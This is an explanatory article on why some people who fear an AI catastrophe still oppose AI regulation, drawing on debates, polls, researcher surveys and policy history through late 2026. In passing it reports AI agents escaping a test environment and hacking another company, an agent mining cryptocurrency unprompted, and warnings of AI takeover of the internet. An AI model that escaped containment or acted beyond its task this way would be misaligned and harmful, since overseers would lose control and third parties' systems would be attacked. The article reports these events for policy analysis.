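# Why some people who fear an AI catastrophe oppose AI regulation

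## What is the puzzle, and what counts as opposing regulation?

Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

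If AI may kill everyone, it seems to follow that government should restrain the companies building it. Governments already make firms show that drugs and nuclear reactors are safe enough before anyone uses them. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, drew that comparison in a late-2025 debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He complained that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

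Yet some people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still oppose regulating it. To their critics this looks like a contradiction. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied with some exasperation to *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024). He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires, but think that worlds without it are "even more doomed". He asked what opponents expected to happen if nobody regulated AI at all.

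But the inference holds only if the rule in question would reduce the danger. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Kokotajlo, denied this for the strongest rules. In his view, the measures that would satisfy someone who puts the chance of doom at 80% carry a significant risk of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments would handle the technology worse than companies. So before calling anyone inconsistent, one has to know what their estimate measures and which rule they oppose.

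### What a risk estimate measures

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is half-joking notation for a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Different people's figures are often not comparable, although people quote them as if they were, and even one person's figure can change a lot with the wording of the question.

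The time span of an estimate matters a good deal. In a set of forum comments, Matthew Barnett, who spends much of his time arguing against the usual case for AI risk, put the chance that all intelligent life on Earth dies out this century at around 1%, but agreed that its eventual extinction is likely. He was also counting AIs as intelligent life, so the 1% does not include a future in which machines kill every human and carry on without us, which most people would call doom. In April 2024 he gave his p(doom) as "not much higher than 10%".

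Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on whether disempowerment counts. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the 2025 debate, asked for a definition before he would give a number, and Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would qualify. Ball answered only for AI systems seizing control of the world and killing large numbers of people, which he put at about 0.01%. Later he described a future that seemed "very likely" to him, in which a small group controls the means of violence, a protected class lives off rents and most people have very little say over their lives. If such an order became permanent, it would arguably meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, and counting it would make Ball's estimate much higher without any change in his views.

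The last complication is whether the estimate assumes that society will respond to the danger. Tegmark said the chance of losing control was over 90% if the United States went on without a regulator for AI. He also called himself "quite optimistic", because he expected governments, including China's, to stop companies from building AI that nobody can control. A survey question can specify this assumption. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard event about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development, which excludes any intervention by society.

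Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 90% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and that there is a 75% chance they will act. Her overall estimate is 30% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%), so she could honestly report either 90% or 30%. Someone else might also say 30% but believe that government action would change nothing, in which case he would have no reason to want it.

### From publishing a safety plan to banning the technology

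Regulation means binding government rules on building or releasing AI. The word covers measures that have little in common beyond that, and they run roughly from light to heavy:

- Transparency rules oblige developers to disclose capabilities, safety plans or incidents, without asking for prior approval. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois in 2026, that make the leading AI companies publish their safety frameworks.
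- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the event. By late 2025 OpenAI and Google were facing lawsuits over physical harm that plaintiffs blamed on chatbots.
- Mandatory testing forces a developer to have its models or its safety practices examined. Massachusetts is among the states with proposals for compulsory audits by outside bodies.
- Licensing requires government permission before a company trains or releases a model. Tegmark's "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American medicines, would work this way.
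- A national pause halts the development of more powerful AI in one country. Congress might, for instance, forbid American firms to train anything stronger than today's best models, whatever Chinese firms did.
- An international ban does the same by agreement among states. Kokotajlo's "maximal proposal" in 2024 would have confined research on human-level AI to a single United Nations project, with member countries voting on each major training run.

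The categories overlap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and strong public support. Ball objected that no legislature could define what it was supposed to ban. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence and could instead require companies to demonstrate to independent experts that a powerful system would stay under control. As Ball noticed, they were then arguing about licensing. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell call this type of rule "approval regulation", meaning a government licence that depends on required experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit the most advanced models.

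Voluntary schemes can drift the same way. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models for government assessment. Within weeks, the government had used the framework to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

Sceptics of regulation tend to like liability best, but it is weakest against the danger at issue here. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded the point and has since given the example of a lesser disaster, a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. That would bankrupt a firm worth $800 billion several times over, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm little reason to guard against anything that large.

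### Dean Ball: for transparency, against licensing

Someone can support the first item on that list and oppose the fourth, as Ball has for years. He is a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. By August 2026 he was working at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the rules he writes about. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53. Wiblin, who interviewed him, attributes the change to the new "reasoning" models, whose abilities had impressed Ball. Ball told a Lawfare podcast that SB 1047's requirement to be open about safety plans was a good idea, even though he opposed the bill. He later drafted his own federal transparency bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), and paired it with a three-year "national learning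 period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary laws.

His fullest statement of principle is *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from the first half of 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In it he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", along with pauses and bans, and calls himself sceptical of existential risk. His one exception is that he wants the state to help manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI, such as attacks on hospitals or power plants. He thinks markets handle such risks badly. He also expects the national-security agencies to step in regardless, and would rather set the limits of their role early than watch them take the technology for themselves.

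By late June the government had withdrawn public access to an Anthropic model, and OpenAI was limiting the release of one of its own models at the government's request. Ball responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* with a plan for Congress to turn the state transparency laws into federal law and for government-certified private auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. He also attacked the June order as "de facto involuntary licensing", saying that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get approval.

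Ball's estimate of extinction is low because he doubts that a superintelligent AI could take over. He does expect one to be built, and told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80% likely. He thinks a hostile system would need capital, have to deal with processes too complex to predict, lack knowledge that exists only inside firms and people's heads, and keep running into human checks, and that these obstacles together would stop it. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* answers each point in turn, noting for example that an experimental AI agent has already mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and that human checks work only if the humans realise what they are dealing with. The reply somewhat weakens the individual points, but it deals less with Ball's actual claim that a system could not overcome all the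 obstacles together.

His position has since shifted. Around the start of September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems, he warned in Hyperdimensional that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He still thought human extinction unlikely. His proposed remedies included an identification system for AI agents, which would be compulsory in many cases.

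### Who stands where

Setting risk estimates against attitudes to binding rules gives four positions. People move between them, so each entry carries a date.

| | Supports binding rules | Opposes binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk estimate** | Max Tegmark, late 2025: loss of control "over 90%" likely without regulation; wants companies to prove safety before release | Matthew Barnett, April 2024: p(doom) "not much higher than 10%"; "quite averse to very strong regulatory controls" |
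| **Low risk estimate** | Dean Ball, first half of 2026: "skeptical of 'existential risk'"; supports rules against catastrophic misuse | Matthew Barnett, January 2026: extinction directly caused by AI "very low"; favours "a presumption of liberty, not caution" |

Barnett appears twice because his later statement belongs in a different row. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports speeding AI up, largely because he thinks delay would cause deaths. It is hard to tell how far his estimate of the risk fell between the two dates, because the earlier figure was for doom in general and the later phrase is about extinction directly caused by AI.

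The columns are rougher than the rows. Ball counts as a supporter although he rejects nearly every AI bill he sees. Barnett counts as an opponent in 2024 although he objected to *very strong* controls and told Kokotajlo he was open to a one-year pause if shown large enough benefits. Given the statements used to place them in opposite corners, they could both vote the same way on a modest disclosure law.

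People who support a modest law can also be accused of inconsistency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given grave warnings about AI and has argued that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called that approach dangerously naive for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. This criticism, that the rule is too weak for the stated danger, is often confused with the accusation of opposing rules altogether.

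There are five competing explanations for why some people who rate the danger high still resist strong rules. They may fear losing a race, a worry Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed in September 2026 when he said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". They may fear government power, and expect a state that controls advanced AI to become a tyranny nobody can remove. They may doubt that rules work, because the companies will capture the regulator or the technology will change faster than the law. They may worry that people will die during a delay whom advanced AI could have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), makes this case, arguing that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Or their resistance may come from self-interest and political identity, as the New York legislator Alex Bores suggested when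 he accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

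## How common is the combination?

Few Americans who fear an AI catastrophe oppose safety rules for AI companies. AI researchers are more divided. Many of them see a substantial risk and do not want progress to slow down, though that is not the same as opposing a law. No survey seems to have compared AI safety workers' p(doom) with their views on a particular rule, so it is unknown how many of them both fear a catastrophe and oppose regulation.

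Pollsters can count the people who fear an AI catastrophe and also oppose a rule on AI only by asking the same respondents about both. Most pollsters publish the total for each view but not the overlap. The totals still limit how large or small the overlap can be. If 60% of people fear a catastrophe and 10% oppose the rule, at most 10% do both. If 60% fear a catastrophe and 70% oppose the rule, at least 30% do both, because the two groups add up to 130%.

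### The general public

In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, Elsey and Moss polled 2,444 American adults online for the think tank Rethink Priorities, weighting the answers to match the population (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). After reading that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, 51% of respondents supported one and 25% opposed it. A larger majority, 70% to 21%, supported having a federal agency regulate AI in roughly the way the FDA approves drugs and medical devices, which is close to licensing.

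Far fewer people expected a disaster. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. If expecting extinction were unrelated to people's views of the agency, 21% of that 22% would have opposed it, which is just under 5% of all adults.

Elsey and Moss found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause, even after controlling for age, sex, education, party and other attitudes to AI. The link with support for the FDA-style agency was also positive, but it was not robust. This is weaker than one would expect if fear of extinction made people want regulation. But the analysis also controlled for how much people worried about AI and whether they expected it to do more harm than good. People who expect AI to kill everyone presumably expect more harm than good, so these controls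 may have hidden part of the effect of expecting extinction.

Democrats supported the agency more than Republicans and independents did, but the parties did not differ noticeably on a pause. Elsey and Moss suggest that some respondents pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. Republicans were, if anything, slightly more likely than Democrats to name AI as the most likely cause of human extinction (6% against 3%), partly because fewer of them chose climate change. Their lower support for the agency therefore probably had more to do with their view of federal agencies than with any belief that AI was safe. Women doubted more than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, yet they favoured a pause more, which is hard to explain by perceived risk alone.

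Americans were considerably more alarmed by September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. So at most 9% of adults both feared for human survival and opposed the standards, and the share would be that high only if every opponent was also worried. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be between 6% and 7%. Worried people are probably less likely than others to oppose safety standards, which would make it lower still.

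People can be concerned about extinction from AI without having a high p(doom). Elsey and Moss criticized an earlier YouGov poll for blurring this distinction, because people who say they are concerned may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it a lot. Counting only the 38% of adults who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" still leaves at most 9% of adults who could be both very concerned and opposed to the standards.

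The combination could be much more common when the measure is a pause. In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI destroys humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, 63% in all. Of those surveyed, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. At least 15% therefore saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. All of them may have been undecided, so the share who saw such a risk and wanted development to continue could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

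Public First put the same questions to people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, and support for continuing from 31% to 40%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report. The statement in favour of continuing mentioned large benefits to humanity, so a respondent could pick it for those benefits without doubting the danger. Among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 61% saw at least a moderate risk, while 44% wanted a pause and 40% did not. Nearly half of Trump's voters also agreed that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring the combination, since the people who agreed were knowingly accepting a risk.

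People who reject a pause may still support regulation. When Quinnipiac offered more choices, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, but they had little confidence in either party to manage it. Such people might well support safety standards in a poll but oppose an actual bill once one of the parties had backed it.

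All these limits are loose because the pollsters did not publish how the answers overlapped. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did relate perceived risk to support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation". People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no difference.

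Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which they showed each respondent pairs of invented proposals and asked which was better. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. The effect was largest among people who thought AI was risky.

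This is good evidence that worry and support for regulation usually go together, but weaker evidence about people who expect a catastrophe. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so respondents who rated the risk as high may have been thinking of job losses or surveillance. The statement "AI requires regulation" also doesn't specify any rule, so even Dean Ball could agree with it.

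### AI researchers

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The median answer to one question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round, whose answers date from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026.

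Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the median in that round had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts also asked what global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly, with 34% choosing faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

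Some researchers must therefore see a serious risk without wanting a slowdown. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress put the risk at 10% or more, they would account for only 34 of the 51 percentage points. If the few who gave no clear answer about speed also belonged to this high-risk group, about 14% of all researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more and prefer the current speed or a faster one. That is the minimum, and it is over a quarter of the high-risk group. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 60%. Among researchers who put the risk at 25% or more, the minimum is zero, since all of them could have preferred slower progress.

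These answers don't show that the researchers oppose regulation, because the question was about speed. A researcher who wants AI to advance quickly may also want compulsory audits or stricter liability, and one who wants slower progress may expect any law to make matters worse. The survey does show that many AI researchers who see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe still don't want to slow down. They did show some concern about the risk, since 72% wanted more research on AI safety and support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% between the two rounds.

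AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. This is the most important gap in the sample, because most of the proposed rules would restrain these employees. The answers were also almost two years old when they were published, and the public argument about AI had become much more heated by then.

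A researcher can also put the risk of extinction at 10% and rarely think about it. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK, a research programme. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict AI Impacts' figures, since an unlikely disaster can rank low among someone's everyday concerns. But it suggests that one reason some researchers with a high p(doom) don't support a law to reduce the risk is that it isn't a priority for them. In AI Impacts' own survey, about 70% were seriously concerned about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. People with those priorities might scrutinise any rule that gave a government more control over AI.

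Experts who focus on AI's harms seem to want governments involved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction. They gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This doesn't show that they would endorse a particular bill, but it suggests that worry and hostility to regulation did not often go together in this group.

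A little evidence comes from a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in early October 2026, after the alarms of September. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. A modest group may have been worried without wanting development slowed or stopped, but 103 people are too few to show how large that group is.

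### People who work on AI safety

The combination is most puzzling among people who work on AI risk professionally, and they are also the group with the least evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, only about ten of them safety researchers. It asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Three-quarters of the safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon", and the rest wanted it sooner. Of the industry researchers and engineers, 36% wanted it as fast as possible.

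Little follows from the quarter of safety researchers who wanted AGI sooner, because they were only two or three people out of ten. The full sample is a bit more useful. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% wanted AGI either soon or as fast as possible, so at least 28% held both opinions. But agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a much weaker commitment than a high p(doom), and the experts who thought such risks were overstated tended to want AGI sooner. Field also did not ask about regulation, and someone who wants AGI "eventually" may hope that companies will hold back without it.

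A larger group answered questions in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people allowed them to publish their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of the spread comes from the wording. One respondent did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after people like us had gone.

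Respondents ranked advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States highest when asked which fields most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. People who thought government action useless or harmful would be unlikely to rank the fields that way, so the survey is some evidence against the idea that the safety community as a whole is hostile to regulation. But the organisers asked about money and staff, not laws, and "policy and governance" covers work on a licensing bill as well as work opposing licensing. The group's other main worry was that people would use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent this. Someone with that fear might want strict rules for AI companies, or might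 want to keep the state well away from them.

### Selection effects

People who think the danger is remote mostly work on something else, so they are less likely to attend a summit on existential security, and their absence pushes the median up. One critic of the survey guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. This selection effect can be very large. Kestin and Soares found that people who came to their Harvard event gave a median of about 50% before it started, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. They give self-selection as one likely reason, alongside the word "unimpeded" in their question and more than two years of progress in AI.

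Libertarians usually object to regulation because it slows technology and economic growth, but for those who expect AI to kill everyone, slowing it down is a reason to support regulation. One libertarian who supports AI regulation for this reason only wants to gain time for alignment research, and doesn't expect officials to solve technical problems or government tests to reliably catch dangerous systems. On this view, even clumsy rules may be worth having, because if disaster is nearly certain anyway, a rule that usually backfires does most of its damage in cases where disaster would have happened without it.

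The same person noticed that the libertarians who campaign for AI regulation tend to be more pessimistic than the other campaigners. This could be true even if libertarians in general are no more pessimistic about AI than other people. A libertarian needs a strong reason to campaign for regulation, and pessimism about AI is one, while other people may join for milder reasons. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's bias. Two unrelated traits become linked within a group when either one can get someone into it.

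As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of 400 people are libertarians and the other half are not, and that exactly half of each group is pessimistic about AI. Suppose also that pessimism makes people more likely to support regulation, while libertarianism makes them less likely to.

| | Number | Support regulation | Oppose regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic libertarians | 100 | 50 | 50 |
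| Optimistic libertarians | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Pessimistic non-libertarians | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Optimistic non-libertarians | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Among the supporters, 50 of the 60 libertarians are pessimists (83%), compared with 90 of the 140 others (64%). Among the opponents, 36% of the libertarians are pessimists, compared with 17% of the others. Anyone who met only supporters or only opponents would therefore think libertarians unusually worried, but in the whole population 50% of both libertarians and others are pessimists.

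The same table shows why the well-known cases are a poor guide to how common the combination is. Of the 200 people in it who fear a catastrophe, 140 support regulation, but they get less attention because their position is not puzzling. The other 60 oppose regulation, and 50 of them are libertarians. If those 50 also write most of the essays on the subject, readers will often come across the combination and may suppose that worried people generally distrust the state.

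A libertarian among those 50 need not be confused, either. The libertarian advocate of regulation concedes that some beliefs would justify switching sides. For example, someone might expect a 90% chance of catastrophe if governments stay out, and a 10% chance of a good future run by technology executives. They might also expect government involvement to cut the chance of catastrophe to 80% but create a 15% chance of dictatorship, leaving only a 5% chance of a good future. This person would tell a pollster that their p(doom) was at least 80%, and would vote against the bill.

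## How have worried people's views on regulation changed?

Many of the best-known people who fear an AI catastrophe want much stronger regulation now than they did a few years ago. In 2022 the usual view among them was that trying to slow AI down was hopeless or harmful. In late 2025 Dario Amodei was asking for little more than transparency rules. In November 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, though he still rejected a pause.

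### Before 2023: a problem for researchers

Before 2023, few politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. The people who worried about it were mostly researchers and members of two overlapping movements: rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and gather on the forum LessWrong, and effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good. They mostly treated the danger as a technical problem. They expected that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and thought somebody had to work out how to align it first.

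In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) called it a mistake to dismiss the idea of actively slowing AI down. Her impression was that worried people had "dismissed and ignored" it, though many took care not to speed AI up. She complained that they would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to persuade enough people not to build a dangerous one. When she asked why, some people said that a slowdown would only delay their deaths by a few years, or that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. Others said that fast progress might be safer, or that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well.

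Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as the fear that a slowdown might mean dying just before AI could have extended one's life, and the pain that people who loved technology felt at siding with Luddites. Some people pictured a slowdown as sabotage or terrorism, or assumed that holding back a technology would be unprecedented. She replied that it happens all the time. For example, the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

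Scott Alexander, a blogger many rationalists read, had taken up the same question that August in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He compared the AI world to one in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Worried people had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies paid for good safety research. Alexander thought that if the safety movement turned on the companies, it would lose that support, and AI researchers might start to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He also thought public shaming would slow only the companies that cared about safety, and that American regulations would do nothing about China, which he called the biggest problem.

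Scott Alexander's dislike of government mattered less to him than his fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to worse people. He imagined a law that let only three big companies research human-level AI and made them do it slowly. "As a sort-of-libertarian, I hate this," he wrote, but he would have accepted it if necessary. He has since become much less worried about losing the lead, at least because of ordinary safety rules. By late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he thought the effect of such rules on the race was so small that "even the sign is uncertain".

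Others give the libertarian streak more weight. Replying to Tabarrok in April 2024, a pseudonymous commenter who regularly talked to AI policy specialists described strong "cultural pressures against policy advocacy". If the field had attracted national-security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", the commenter suggested, people might have found it obvious that the government should decide what happens and ridiculous to get companies involved. This is the recollection of one person who wanted more regulation, but Grace had also noticed a "quasi-taboo" on talk of slowing AI down.

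The silence has other explanations. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in the field believed that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's permission, and preferred to deal quietly with executives and officials. They also had little reason to think politicians would listen. One participant in a forum discussion recalled that President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the danger, and that the administration decided to ignore it because the threat wasn't immediate.

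All of this is closer to neglect than to opposition. There were hardly any bills to oppose, and people who ignore an option because they think it impossible may well support it once it looks possible.

### 2023 to 2025: two statements and a bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. In an open letter later that month, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk signed the letter, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI would probably kill everyone, did not, because he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. None of the leading companies paused, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

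In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement mentioned no policy, so signatories could later oppose a particular law without contradicting it. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence of who took the risk seriously in 2023, but almost no evidence of who wanted regulation.

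When worried people started proposing specific rules, they found that they disagreed. In 2023 one member of LessWrong complained that people with high estimates of doom were taking over a community that used to have room for everyone, including those who put the risk at about 0.1% and those who were simply interested in intelligence. The member wrote that the proposed rules would damage things the others cared about, and that supporters of the rules mentioned side effects only to play them down.

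Richard Ngo described a similar split in his reply to Tabarrok. He wrote that people who put the chance of doom at 10% had until recently been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but he doubted they still were. He borrowed a principle from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that someone who believes everything is doomed should be especially careful not to do damage, because the best remaining hope is that they are wrong.

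People who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about California's SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe, but they would not have needed a license to release one. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers and both very worried, supported the bill. Altman, Musk and Amodei had all called AI a possible threat to humanity, but their responses to the bill differed. Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk said California should probably pass it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed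 its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### 2026: asking for brakes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the idea.

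The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was skilful drafting, because people could sign whether or not they believed it was time to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The signatories disagreed a good deal, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that governance would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

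The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many of these people would support a particular law. In 2022, Alexander feared, among other things, that talk of a slowdown would turn AI researchers against the safety movement. The signatures are evidence against this, since four years later more than a thousand people at AI companies were asking for the means to slow down.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that AI agents could go after targets unrelated to their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet. He hoped that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

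The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and agreements between American companies might need a waiver from antitrust law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Because passing laws takes time, Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

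Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Hassabis also supported the essay but said the details needed work, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Two days later, President Trump rejected the executives' calls and suggested he was unwilling to intervene in AI development. By the end of the month he was dismissing the insiders' warnings as a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*.

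Trump is a poor example of someone who fears an AI catastrophe but opposes regulation, because he rejects the warnings too. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is a slightly better example. He accepted that AI's risks were growing and still opposed hasty regulation that might help China, but he also dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Meanwhile, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was helping to draft a bipartisan bill with safety rules for the riskiest models.

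### Three records: Altman, Musk and Amodei

Altman, Musk and Amodei have talked about AI risk in public for years, so readers can compare what each said about the danger with what he wanted done about it at the time.

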